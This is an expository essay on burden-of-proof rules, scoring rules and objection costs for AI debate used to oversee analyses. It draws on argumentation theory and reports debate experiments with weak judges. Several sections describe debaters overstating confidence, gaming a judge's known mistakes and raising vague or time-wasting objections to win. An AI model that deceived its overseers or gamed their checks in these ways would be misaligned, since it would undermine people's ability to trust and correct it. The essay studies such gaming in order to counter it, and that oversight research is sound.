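Whoever writes the rules chooses the values of α, β and γ. Suppose they are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, and the debaters disagree about whether the proponent compared the trainees with suitable workers. The proponent argues that both groups earned similar wages for three years before the programme, and the judge gives this argument a weight of 0.8. The critic argues that the trainees had volunteered and may have been more ambitious, and the judge gives this 0.4. The proponent meets the preponderance standard because 0.8 is more than 0.4, and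 the clear and convincing standard because 0.8 is above 0.7 and the lead of 0.4 is above 0.3. But the proponent fails to prove the point beyond reasonable doubt, because the critic's argument weighs more than 0.2.

More supporting evidence wouldn't help the proponent here, even if the judge gave it a weight of 1. The proponent has to weaken the objection, for example by comparing the trainees with people who volunteered but were turned away because the course was full. So a strict standard affects what kind of work the proponent has to do, as well as how much.

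Which side has the burden of proof matters as much as the standard. Gordon and colleagues return to the murder case and suppose that the two witnesses, one describing the knife attack and the other the chance to run away, are equally persuasive. The plea of self-defence then succeeds in a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to disprove it, but fails in a civil case about the same killing, where the defendant has to prove it.

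Gordon and Walton compare only the strongest argument on each side instead of adding up the weights, because arguments often depend on one another. Two witnesses who agree normally make a stronger case than one, but they make a weaker case if they come from a group whose members are more likely to back each other up when lying. Under this rule, an AI debater that can write 50 arguments in a second gains nothing by doing so. The drawback is that two independent studies count for no more than the better one, unless the judge treats them as a single, stronger argument.

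They also reject defining standards as probabilities, such as 0.51 for preponderance, mainly because people argue about facts precisely when they lack the statistics that a probability calculation needs. This is a fair point about many disputes, but the judge has no statistics for the weights either, and α, β and γ mean little unless a weight of 0.8 means roughly the same thing from one debate to the next. Prakken and Sartor, by contrast, say that their account of the three burdens also works with a probability and a numerical standard.

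### Deriving the standard from the cost of mistakes

Probabilities have one great advantage, which is that the judge can work out the standard from the harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, a the cost of false acceptance and r the cost of false rejection. If the judge accepts the claim, the expected cost is (1 − p) × a. If the judge rejects it, the expected cost is p × r. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p) × a < p × r, which rearranges to

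p > a / (a + r)

When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. Kaplow (2012) finds in *Burden of Proof* that this is the usual justification for the civil standard in American courts, where judges and textbooks say that a mistaken verdict for the plaintiff is no worse than one for the defendant. If false acceptance is nine times as bad as false rejection, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9.

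Suppose that keeping a useless training programme would waste $9 million, that cancelling a useful one would lose $1 million, and that the judge thinks the wage analysis is 85% likely to be right that the programme works. Accepting the analysis has an expected cost of 0.15 × $9 million = $1.35 million, and rejecting it has an expected cost of 0.85 × $1 million = $0.85 million. The official should therefore cancel the programme even though it probably works. If the two costs were swapped, the threshold for accepting the analysis would fall from 0.9 to 0.1, and the official should keep a programme that probably does nothing, as long as the chance that it works is above 10%. Accepting a claim here means acting as if it were true, which does not require believing it.

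The threshold of proof depends only on how harmful it is to accept a false claim relative to rejecting a true one. Kaplow points out that high stakes, which people often cite to defend a strict standard, make both mistakes worse. If both become ten times as harmful, the threshold stays the same. He compares the judge to a doctor deciding whether to operate. It would be absurd to operate on everyone who is more than 50% likely to have a disease without asking how much surgery helps the sick and harms the healthy.

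Kaplow objects to fixed thresholds because they ignore how people respond. If courts demand stronger evidence before finding anyone liable, fewer people will avoid harmless activities for fear of a mistaken verdict. More harmless acts will then come before the courts, so the number of innocent people found liable can rise even though each of them is less likely to lose. He also imagines a town where the police ticket parked cars at random and the court upholds half the tickets by tossing a coin. Nobody pays the meter, because the court gives them no reason to, and so every conviction is correct.

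The same could happen in training. A judge who rejects wage analyses at random gives the proponent no reason to be careful, and if all the proponent's analyses are careless as a result, every rejection is correct. So developers can't tell how well a judge is working just from the share of its rejections that are correct. The threshold formula is better justified when the official is deciding about the programme, because the analysis already exists and the official is choosing what to do next. When verdicts train the debaters, developers also have to consider what the debaters would learn from each standard.

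### Why a standard for each step is not a standard for the whole

Suppose the official needs to be 95% sure that the analysis contains no error. If errors in its 100 steps are independent, the judge needs to be about 99.95% sure of each step, because the probabilities multiply and the hundredth root of 0.95 is about 0.9995. Requiring 95% for each step is not enough, and even 99% would leave, as before, only about a 37% chance that all 100 are correct.

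| Steps | Certainty needed per step for 90% overall | For 95% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.95% | 99.49% |
| 100 | 99.895% | 99.949% |
| 1,000 | 99.989% | 99.995% |

A good approximation is to divide the total doubt allowed by the number of steps. If 5% is allowed over 100 steps, each step gets 0.05%. This is safe even if the errors are related, because the chance that at least one step is wrong can never be more than the sum of the separate chances. The 37% figure, by contrast, assumes that the errors are independent. The chance that all the steps were correct would be 99% if every error came from one bad file, so that either every step was wrong or none was, and zero if no two steps could ever be wrong together.

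Some errors make no difference to the conclusion, and a flawed analysis can still reach the right answer, so the 37% chance that all 100 steps are correct is not the probability that the programme raised wages. If each step has a 1% chance of error and only one error in ten is serious, the chance of a serious error is 0.1% per step, and the whole analysis has about a 90% chance of avoiding one.

The definitions in Gordon and Walton don't capture this build-up of doubt. An argument counts when each of its premises passes its own test, so an argument with 100 premises that each barely pass still counts. A careful judge would give it a low weight, but the model doesn't require that.

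People may not be able to apply such strict standards at all. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments in which people debated physics problems by breaking each answer into smaller claims. In two arguments for correct answers that it examines, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim for the honest side to win, which Barnes and Christiano call "probably unreasonable". Telling 99% from 99.95% is harder still, because a judge would see only about one error in every 2,000 steps that merit 99.95% confidence.

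But the judge doesn't have to spread the doubt evenly. If 99 routine steps, such as merging files, are each 99.99% certain, together they use up about 1 of the 5 percentage points of doubt allowed. The choice of comparison group then needs to be only about 96% certain, a level people can at least discuss sensibly. How many routine steps the judge should check is a separate problem.

Debaters can also help by stating their doubts as probabilities that the judge can combine. Suppose the critic knows that either step 20 or step 60 is wrong, but not which. If it gives each a 50% chance of being right, a judge who treats them as independent will think there is a 25% chance that both are right, when the true figure is zero. Barnes and Christiano therefore ask debaters to state each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps are right. The critic then gives step 20 a 50% chance, and step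 60 no chance if step 20 is right. Multiplying these probabilities gives the correct chance that every step is right, whether or not the steps are independent.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

All this assumes that the debaters say how sure they really are, and picking a winner gives them a reason not to. In Barnes and Christiano's example, the honest probability that a claim is true is 98%, but the dishonest debater says 99.99%. When the claim turns out to be true, which happens 98% of the time, the dishonest debater looks better for having been more confident, and wins. If developers train both models to win as often as possible, both will learn to exaggerate.

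The solution is to pay debaters according to a scoring rule and train them to maximise their average score instead of their number of wins. Under a logarithmic rule, a debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that it gave to what actually happened. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. For a step in the wage analysis that has a 98% chance of being right, they are:

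| | Debater says 98% | Debater says 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the step is right | −0.0202 | −0.0001 |
| Score if the step is wrong | −3.912 | −9.210 |
| Expected score | −0.098 | −0.184 |

The expected score for saying 98% is 0.98 × (−0.0202) + 0.02 × (−3.912) = −0.098. For saying 99.99% it is 0.98 × (−0.0001) + 0.02 × (−9.210) = −0.184. In 50 such steps, the overconfident debater will on average score about 0.02 better on each of 49 steps and 5.3 worse on the one that is wrong.

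Under a logarithmic scoring rule, if the true probability of a claim is p and the debater says q, its expected score is p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q). This is highest when q = p, so if the true probability is 98%, the debater does best by saying 98%. A debater that claims complete certainty and is wrong gets a score of minus infinity, so developers would probably limit the probabilities that debaters can state.

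The rule stops working if the developers only use the scores to declare the higher-scoring debater the winner. The overconfident debater still scores higher in 98% of debates, so the models would learn to exaggerate again. To prevent this, the developers have to train the models on the size of the scores.

Someone also has to find out whether the step was right. If the judge decides this, a debater gets the best score by predicting the judge's opinion, and where the judge tends to make a particular mistake, the debater can improve its score by being confident in that mistake. Developers can reduce the problem by scoring probabilities on steps they can check by other means, such as whether merging the two wage files dropped any workers.

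## Deciding which objections have to be answered

The rules for the wage debate must also specify which of the critic's objections the proponent has to answer. If every question requires an answer, a critic can wear down a proponent whose analysis is sound, but a proponent who is free to ignore questions can skip the ones that would expose a flaw.

Van Laar and Krabbe address this problem with the burden of criticism, which is what a critic owes after raising an objection. In their test-tube dialogue, Bruce may ask Wilma why she doubts his claim about the phosphorus before he defends it. He still owes her an argument, but her answer could show which point they need to settle first. If she has a further test for phosphorus in mind, he can run it or explain why it is unnecessary, instead of wasting time defending work she already trusts.

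### How much an objection tells the proponent

Van Laar and Krabbe rank objections by how much guidance they give the proponent about what to answer. Suppose Bruce claims that there is no living organism in a tube. If Wilma responds with a pure challenge, such as "Why is there no living organism in this tube?", she gives him very little guidance. A denial sounds stronger but gives no more, whether it is weak (Bruce hasn't shown the tube to be lifeless and probably can't) or strong (there is life in it).

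A bound challenge names a specific consideration. Wilma might ask whether arsenic could replace phosphorus, and Bruce would then know he has to rule this out or show that it doesn't matter. A counterargument gives reasons for a strong denial. Wilma might argue that there is life in the tube because she put in microbes that can use arsenic. An argued challenge gives reasons for questioning something the participants normally take for granted. Biologists usually grant that nothing lives without phosphorus, so if Wilma wants to question that, she should explain what has changed.

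In the wage case, the objections and the critic's obligations look like this:

| Objection | Example | What the critic owes if the proponent asks |
|---|---|---|
| Pure challenge | "Why trust step 40?" | Nothing, unless step 40 is a presumption |
| Weak denial | "You haven't shown that step 40 is right, and probably can't" | Nothing, unless step 40 is a presumption |
| Strong denial | "Step 40 is wrong" | An argument that it is wrong |
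| Bound challenge | "Why trust step 40? It may have dropped workers who moved house" | Nothing more, unless step 40 is a presumption |
| Counterargument | "Step 40 is wrong, because it dropped 400 workers" | A defence of that argument |
| Argued challenge | "The statistics office changed its software, so we should stop taking its records on trust" | A defence of its reasons for questioning the presumption |

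The critic who makes the bound challenge doesn't have to claim that step 40 dropped any workers, which the critic would then have to prove. The critic can instead make a "cautious assertion", an idea Van Laar and Krabbe borrow from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. It means roughly "this is so, for all you have shown", and it guides the proponent just as well as a flat assertion would.

Presumptions get more protection because the proponent may have entered the debate relying on them. A critic who challenges one must explain the doubt if the proponent asks, and must also argue that the challenge is appropriate if asked to do so. When the critic challenges any other statement, the proponent may ask for an explanation but can't insist on one. Van Laar and Krabbe still think that a critic who has a reason should share it, because this improves the discussion. Neither side may challenge statements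 that both agreed at the outset to keep fixed, such as the axioms in a mathematical discussion. In the wage debate, the definition of "wages" could be one of these.

Van Laar and Krabbe list nine fallacies, six of which are committed by the critic. Three of these six are attacking a claim that the proponent never made, challenging a fixed point, and accepting an argument for a step but later questioning the step without withdrawing anything previously accepted. The critic's other three are refusing to explain a challenge to a presumption (which they call "thwarting"), refusing to justify such a challenge, and refusing to support a denial.

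A proponent commits a fallacy if it demands proof of the opposite from a critic who has only expressed doubt. "Then prove that it's wrong" is a fair reply to "Step 40 is wrong", but not to "Why trust step 40?" The proponent also makes a mistake if it asks the critic to justify raising an ordinary question, or if it tries to leave the discussion without losing by pretending that the critic has attacked a fixed point.

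### Critics who want to win

Marcelo Dascal, who commented on the paper when van Laar and Krabbe presented it, doubted that critics have a duty to help in every kind of debate. In what he calls a dispute, each side is trying to beat the other, so giving the other side useful advice would be self-defeating. An AI critic trained on verdicts is in this position. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because the judge can't see what the critic is withholding.

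However, a critic that only wants to win may have a reason to be specific. Macagno (2013), in a commentary on a related paper by van Laar, notes that a vague challenge requires little of the critic but leaves the proponent free to choose its reply. If the critic asks why anyone should accept a policy, the proponent can cite an expert, a goal or a consequence. If the critic instead asks whether any expert supports it, the proponent has fewer options, but the critic may have to explain why an expert's support matters. In the wage debate, the proponent can answer "Why trust step 40?" with its best evidence for the step, but it can't do that when asked "Did step 40 drop workers who moved house?" So a critic that has found a real weakness will often do better by naming it, while one that has found nothing will prefer to stay vague. The judge can take this into account.

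### Questions that need evidence behind them

Walton's theory starts from common forms of argument, which he calls argumentation schemes, and attaches a list of critical questions to each. *Critical questions in computational models of legal argument* (Walton and Gordon, 2005) gives the example of a medical examiner who says that tissue from a crime scene matches a suspect's DNA. Someone who concludes from her statement that the tissue matches is arguing from expert opinion. A critic can ask six questions. How credible is she as an expert? Is she an expert in the right field? What exactly did she say? Is she trustworthy? Do other experts agree? Does she have evidence?

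On the standard account that Godden and Walton (2007) describe, the examiner's opinion creates a presumption in favour of the match. Asking a critical question is enough to defeat that presumption, and the proponent then has to answer. Walton also held this view in the 1990s.

Walton and Gordon instead hold that some of the questions need evidence. Anyone who cites the examiner assumes that she is an expert in the right field, that she said what the proponent reports, and that she had some basis for it. Four of the six questions test these assumptions, so asking them is enough to weaken the argument. The other two are about her honesty and about other experts. A critic who suggests that she is biased has to produce evidence of bias, and one who suggests that other experts disagree has to report what they said. Walton says that these two questions concern exceptions, which are unusual circumstances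 in which the argument would fail.

In the wage case, "Were the untrained workers similar to the trainees?" tests an assumption, so the proponent should have to answer it. "Did someone falsify the wage records?" raises an exception, so the critic should have to say why it thinks so. But many questions could go in either group. For example, the rules would have to specify how the judge should treat the question of whether the software has a bug.

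Walton and Godden (2005), in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, also ask when the questioning should stop. They hold that once the proponent has replied, the critic has to show that the reply is unsatisfactory. The reply doesn't always need new evidence and may only report what the proponent considered in reaching the conclusion. So the critic eventually has to contribute something new, which would prevent an endless series of "why?" questions. But a language model can write a fluent, empty answer to almost anything, and under this rule the answer stands until the critic exposes it, so the critic again has to put in most of the effort.

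A critic who does need evidence also has to know how much. Walton and Gordon describe two legal theories of how much evidence it takes to defeat a presumption. In their example, a man fell on a dark staircase and sued the building's owner. The owner said she had posted him a letter warning that the lights were out, and the law presumes that a properly posted letter arrives. The man might testify that he checks his mail every day and never received it. Under the "bursting bubble" theory of the American legal scholars Thayer and Wigmore, any evidence against a presumption can defeat it, so his testimony would be enough. Under the rival theory of Morgan and McCormick, he has to prove that the letter probably did not arrive. In the case of the wage records, the critic would have to show only that something unusual had happened at the statistics office under the first theory, but that the records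 were probably wrong under the second.

### Explaining a doubt without proving it

Van Laar (2014), in *Motivated Doubts*, argues that Walton's theory leaves out an option between asking a bare question and arguing for the opposite claim. The critic can question a statement and give a reason for the doubt, without claiming that the statement is false. Van Laar applies this to what he calls normality premises, which say that nothing exceptional is going on. In his view, a critic who attacks one of these premises has to explain the doubt but doesn't have to prove the premise false. For example, a lawyer questioning the DNA match could point out that the laboratory mixed up two samples last month. This gives the other side something to answer, even though it doesn't show that the laboratory mixed up these samples.

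His reason is partly practical. Explaining a doubt is much easier than convincing someone of the opposite, so more critics will speak up, and proponents can answer the doubts that critics actually have. This matters in AI debate too, because a judge who demands proof of every exception makes refutation hard again.

This rule is weak because a language model can invent a reason to doubt any step. It could say that some workers may have moved abroad, that others may have changed their names, and so on for all 100 steps, and each reason would count as an explanation. A stricter version of the rule might require the critic to point to something the judge can check, such as a notice from the statistics office announcing a change of software. The critic would still not have to prove that the change affected the wage figures.

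### "There is a flaw somewhere, but I cannot say where"

An honest critic of a long analysis may be able to say only that it contains an error somewhere. Perhaps the critic has done its own analysis and reached the opposite conclusion, or has seen many similar analyses and knows that most contain an error. But Barnes and Christiano point out that a dishonest debater can make the same objection to a sound argument.

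*The Ways Of Criticism* (2010), also by Krabbe and van Laar, distinguishes requests for an argument from assertions that the other side's argument has a flaw. "There is a flaw somewhere" is an assertion, and it is a strong denial of the claim that every step is sound, but not of the claim that the programme raised wages. A more cautious critic would say only that the proponent hasn't ruled out a flaw, which is a weak denial. Neither is a bound challenge, because neither gives the proponent anything specific to answer.

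The theories lead to very different results:

| Rule | What the critic owes | What the proponent then owes |
|---|---|---|
| Van Laar and Krabbe, if it is a weak denial | Nothing, unless it challenges a presumption | An argument for the steps in doubt |
| Van Laar and Krabbe, if it is a strong denial | An argument that there is a flaw, if the proponent asks for one | A reply to that argument |
| Walton's earlier view | Nothing | An answer about whether the steps are sound |
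| Walton's later view, if the flaw is an exception | Evidence of a flaw | Nothing until the critic gives some |
| Van Laar's motivated doubt | A reason to suspect a flaw | A reply to that reason |

On Walton's later view, whether a critic needs evidence for an objection depends largely on its wording. "Are all 100 steps correct?" looks like a question about an assumption, which the critic can ask without evidence, while "One of the 100 steps is wrong" looks like an allegation, which needs evidence. A critic trained to win will therefore learn to ask the question. The judge would be safer treating the two alike, because the proponent would have to do the same work to answer either.

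Van Laar and Krabbe count it as a fallacy for a critic that has accepted every step of an argument and the inference from them to reject the conclusion without withdrawing anything. This is sensible for a short argument, where the critic can reread the premises and choose one to withdraw. But if an argument has 100 steps, the critic can reasonably think that each is 99% likely to be right and also that at least one is probably wrong. The judge should therefore let the critic withdraw its acceptance of the whole argument without naming a step.

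Van Laar's rule seems the most useful of these if the critic's reason is about this particular analysis. A critic that has its own analysis showing that wages stayed flat should share it. The proponent then has to explain why the two analyses reach different results, and comparing them may reveal the bad step. If the critic knows only that such analyses often contain errors, the judge can use this to estimate how reliable the analysis is, but the proponent has nothing to reply to. The judge will still need a default verdict for cases where nobody finds the flaw.

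### Charging for objections

Another approach is to let the critic pursue any objection it likes but penalize it for doing so. In Barnes and Christiano's debates, each round ends with one debater choosing a smaller claim to examine next, until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to assess. At first, a random draw decided which debater chose. A dishonest debater could then return to the same question whenever it won the draw, so the debate might never reach a claim the judge could assess.

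Their solution was "recursion payments". At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they would give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither would, the debate ends. If only one would, that debater chooses what to examine next. If both would, a random draw picks which of them chooses.

Let k be the charge, q the probability that an objection succeeds, and g the score the critic gains if it does. The critic should pursue the objection only when

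q × g > k

Suppose a critic loses 0.05 points for each objection it pursues and gains 1 point if the objection succeeds. An objection is then worth pursuing only if it has more than a 5% chance of success. A critic that has found the error at step 63 will still object, but one that questions sound steps to waste time will lose a point after 20 attempts. The judge doesn't have to decide whether the critic's reasons are good enough, which helps when the judge knows less than the debaters.

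The charge also deters an honest critic that knows there is a flaw but not where it is. If only one of the 100 steps is wrong, examining a random step has a 1% chance of finding it, which gains the critic 0.01 points on average, less than the 0.05 charge. Cutting the charge to 0.005 would make the search worthwhile, but a dishonest critic could then raise 200 pointless objections for a total charge of one point. If two critics have the same chance of success, any charge that deters one also deters the other.

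Like the scoring rule for probabilities, deducting points works only if the developers train on the size of the scores. A critic that is trained only to win and expects to lose as things stand has no reason to save its points.

### Experiments with a single critic

These rules are useful only if the judge can tell a good objection from a bad one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a weaker judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, in which the solver must work out a rule from examples and produce a grid of coloured squares. A program can check the answers to both.

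In each experiment, a strong model proposed an answer and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Under consultancy, the proposer defended its answer and nobody replied. Under debate, the same strong model also acted as a critic, which could choose whether to agree with the answer. The judge could see the problem and the answer in both cases, so the critic wasn't just supplying hidden information.

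Elasky and colleagues measured the verdicts by macro-F1, a score that a judge can't inflate by always giving the same verdict. For correct answers, precision is the share of the answers the judge accepted that really were correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the judge accepted. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same calculation for incorrect answers gives a second F1, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct and the judge accepts all 100. It is right 75% of the time. Its F1 is 0.86 for correct answers but zero for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

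They tested five pairs of models, from Alibaba (Qwen), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Opus) and OpenAI (gpt-oss). The table shows how many points debate added to macro-F1 compared with consultancy, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the answer for itself.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked: consultancy, then debate |
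|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs and made no measurable difference to the other two. When the judge was given simpler instructions, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable figure. The gains therefore range from about 7 to 16 points.

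In the three pairs that benefited, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while false rejections stayed roughly the same. The critic gave the judge specific reasons to reject a wrong answer, such as an input on which the program would fail. Opus was a partial exception. Without arguments, its judge tended to reject correct answers, and the critic's first message helped mainly by leading it to accept more of them.

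Two conditions separated the successful pairs from the others. First, the critic had to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer. In the gpt-oss pair the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points better. Second, the judge had to check the critic's objection. The two judges that gained nothing tended to summarise the objection without testing it.

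Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed them and showed the judge only the answer and the critic's first message, verdicts in the three successful pairs matched those from full debates 94% to 99% of the time. A single critique did just as well as a debate and takes less work. However, the researchers measured only verdicts, so rebuttals might still be useful in training.

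The judge's instructions included burden rules. They told it to work through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, mark a program wrong only if it could give an input on which the program failed, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Removing all four instructions raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 under consultancy from 69.2 to 77.4 points but hardly changed it under debate. The gpt-oss judge did worse without them in every format, partly because it more often returned verdicts that the software couldn't read. Developers can't assume a burden rule that works for one judge will work for another.

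The critic also helped a stronger judge less. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the smaller judge in the first pair, with the original instructions, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points.

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are few, and call their explanation "a hypothesis well-supported within our experimental set, not a law established at scale". Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and both failed in the other two, so we can't tell from the experiments whether one matters more. The successful pairs were also the most capable, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two conditions from the effect of general ability.

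The critics were also more cooperative than those that worried Dascal. They could agree with the proposer, and nobody had trained them to win. They mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers and seldom invented objections. The results are therefore good evidence that an honest, capable critic can help a weaker judge, but little evidence of how well the judge would cope with a critic that raises false objections on purpose.

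Before using a critic, developers could test it and the judge on analyses with known errors, to see whether the critic finds more of them and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. In the wage case, the judge could count the rows to check an objection that a merge dropped 400 workers. An objection to the choice of comparison group would be much harder to check, and Elasky and colleagues did not test tasks of that kind.

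## Judging claims that something does not exist

The critic may also search the wage analysis and find no flaw. The proponent will then say that there is none, and the judge has to decide how strongly the search supports that claim. The popular saying that nobody can prove a negative suggests that the support is weak.

Standage (2011), in *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe*, defends the saying that you can't prove a negative. As a journalist, he has often heard people demand proof that a new technology does no harm, and he thinks nobody could supply it. People can look for harm in different ways, but finding none doesn't show that there is none, just as seeing only white swans doesn't rule out a black one.

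Hales (2007), in *You Can Prove a Negative*, replies that no professional logician believes the saying "you can't prove a negative." Logicians can prove the negative claim that no statement is both true and false. Anyone who can prove a claim can also prove that it is not false, which is another negative. The saying is itself a negative, so a proof of it would refute it.

Hales also argues from evidence that unicorns never existed. If they had, there would be fossils of them, and there are none. He concedes that a search for Bigfoot can't give certainty, because the creature might be hiding in the next stand of trees. But observation doesn't give certainty about positive generalisations either. "All swans are white" seemed true until people found black swans in Australia.

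### What makes a negative hard to prove

Hales is right that the word "not" isn't the problem. Standage's point survives, though, because some claims are much harder to prove than their opposites. The hard ones are about every member of a large group, and they can be worded either way:

| Claim | Wording | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| "Step 63 is not sound" | Negative | One error in that step |
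| "Not all of the untrained workers had jobs" | Negative | One worker without a job |
| "Every step is sound" | Positive | A check of all 100 steps, or a general proof |
| "No other study contradicts this one" | Negative | A search of every study on the subject |

A rule that eases the burden of proof for negative claims would be easy to exploit, because a proponent could reword "every step is sound" as "no step is unsound" and ask for more lenient treatment.

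The number of possibilities to search also affects how hard it is to prove that something does not exist. A program can show that a merge dropped no workers by comparing the identity numbers before and after. It can't do the same for "nothing but the training explains the rise in wages", because nobody has a complete list of possible explanations. The analysis has only 100 steps, but a single step can go wrong in ways nobody has thought of, so even "step 40 is sound" may be hard to prove by searching for errors.

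A general proof that something does not exist makes it unnecessary to search for it. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number without examining every prime. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, the result has a prime factor that isn't on the list. In a wage analysis, this kind of proof is possible for some steps, such as the algebra behind an estimate, but not for the choice of comparison group.

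### Short proofs of "yes" and of "no"

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has a precise version of this contrast. Suppose 100 switches must obey a set of rules, such as "switch 1 is on or switch 7 is off". Anyone who knows a setting of the switches that obeys every rule can prove that one exists by showing it, and a computer can quickly check it against each rule. The obvious way to prove that no setting works is to check all 2^100 of them, about 1.3 × 10^30.

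Some impossible sets of rules have much shorter proofs, for example if one rule requires switch 1 to be on and another requires it to be off. But nobody has found a type of proof that is short for every impossible set, where "short" means that its length grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, and co-NP is the class whose "no" answers do. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes are different, but no one has proved it.

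Some questions have short proofs whether the answer is yes or no. For example, 8,633 has no factor between 2 and 50. The proof is that 8,633 = 89 × 97, and both of these are prime, so its only factor below 89 is 1. A judge can check this without trying all 49 possible factors. So before accepting that a negative claim can't be proved, a judge can reasonably ask whether its proponent has a short proof like this one.

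These classes leave out the difficulty of finding a proof, which is the critic's main problem in a long analysis. They also assume a checker that makes no mistakes, unlike a real judge.

### When an argument from ignorance is sound

An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. Textbooks usually list it as a fallacy, but Walton describes cases in which it is reasonable. In one, a thorough FBI investigation finds no evidence that Bob is a Soviet spy. The investigating commission could tentatively conclude that he isn't one, though it couldn't claim to be certain. Walton adds that this may not be an argument from ignorance, because the commission has learned something about Bob.

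The dry cleaner accused of losing a dress won because the customer had the burden of proof. The judge would have ruled in his favour even if a fire had destroyed his books and left him with no evidence.

Tuzet (2015), in *On the Absence of Evidence*, explains the difference by separating what a court may believe from how it must act. If nobody has produced evidence for a claim, the court can't conclude that the claim is certainly false. It may conclude that the claim is plausibly false if someone has searched properly for evidence, as the FBI did. It may also conclude that it should *treat* the claim as false if the side making it had the burden of proof.

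The judge in the wage case should say whether the verdict means that the critic searched well and found nothing, or only that the critic had the burden of proof and didn't meet it. The first gives the official some reason to believe the analysis, while the second gives the official a decision but hardly any reason to believe the analysis.

Tuzet also distinguishes negative evidence from an absence of evidence. Someone who looks at the snow outside a house and sees no footprints has negative evidence, while someone who hasn't looked doesn't know whether there are any. People say "there is no evidence" in both cases. If the proponent says there is no evidence of errors in the wage records, the judge should ask whether anyone has checked them.

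A partial search can leave a suspicious gap. Tuzet borrows an example from the legal scholar David Kaye: a woman concedes that either of two men could be the father of her child but has only one of them tested. Even if the test points to him, her case is weaker than it would be if a test had also excluded the other man. A proponent that reports results for one comparison group and ignores an obvious alternative leaves a similar gap.

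Even a thorough search shows little if the thing would probably have left no evidence where people looked. Walton (2008), in *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence*, gives the example of historians who searched Roman tombstones and accounts of military campaigns and found no decorations awarded after a soldier's death. They could conclude that the Romans didn't award any, because such awards would probably appear there. Spies try to leave no evidence, so the FBI might investigate Bob just as thoroughly as the historians investigated the Romans and still learn less. Hales's unicorn argument has the same weakness, since it depends on how likely it is that unicorns would have left fossils people could find.

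### How much an empty search should count

Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, measure the strength of arguments from negative evidence with Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence. Their main example is a drug that researchers call safe because tests found no toxic effects. The strength of that argument depends on how likely the drug seemed to be toxic before testing, how often the tests detect toxic drugs, and how often they correctly clear safe ones.

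The same calculation works for the wage analysis. Let a flaw be an error serious enough to overturn the conclusion, and let

- f be the probability of a flaw before the search,
- d be the critic's detection rate, meaning the probability that it finds a flaw if there is one, and
- s be the probability that it reports nothing if there is no flaw.

If the critic reports nothing, the probability that there is a flaw anyway is

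f × (1 − d) / [f × (1 − d) + (1 − f) × s]

Suppose that the probability of a flaw is 50% and the critic never raises a false alarm, so f = 0.5 and s = 1. If the critic would find a flaw 90% of the time but reports none, the probability that there is one falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. If it would find a flaw only 5% of the time, the probability falls only to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.5), or about 49%. Both critics report "no flaw found", but the second report gives the judge almost no information.

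The starting probability also makes a large difference:

| Chance of a flaw before the search | After an empty search with d = 5% | With d = 50% | With d = 90% | With d = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 48.7% | 33.3% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 81.8% | 47.4% | 8.3% |

To be 95% sure that there is no flaw, a judge who starts from even odds needs a critic with a detection rate of about 95%.

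False alarms make a critic's silence weaker evidence that an analysis is sound. If the critic with the 90% detection rate also objects to 20% of sound analyses, its silence leaves an 11% chance of a flaw instead of 9%. If the critic with the 5% detection rate has the same false alarm rate, its silence raises the chance of a flaw from 50% to 54%, because it objects to sound analyses more often than to flawed ones.

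An American drug case shows why detection matters. The government found a large marijuana field on Robert Fuesting's property and charged him with intending to sell the drug. As Tuzet recounts, Fuesting wanted his banker and his lawyer to testify that his accounts showed no large sums of money. The judge excluded the testimony because there were too many other plausible explanations for the absence of such sums. A dealer who kept his cash at home, for example, could have had the same bank statements as an innocent man.

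Repeating a search helps only if the new search can find what the old one missed. If there are no false alarms, each independent search that finds nothing multiplies the odds of a flaw by 1 − d, where d is the chance of detecting a flaw that exists. Twenty such searches with a 5% detection rate would reduce the chance of a flaw from 50% to about 26%. But if the 20 critics are copies of one model and all overlook the same errors, the chance could stay close to 49%. Developers can run thousands of copies cheaply, so a judge shouldn't treat the number of critics alone as strong evidence that there is no flaw.

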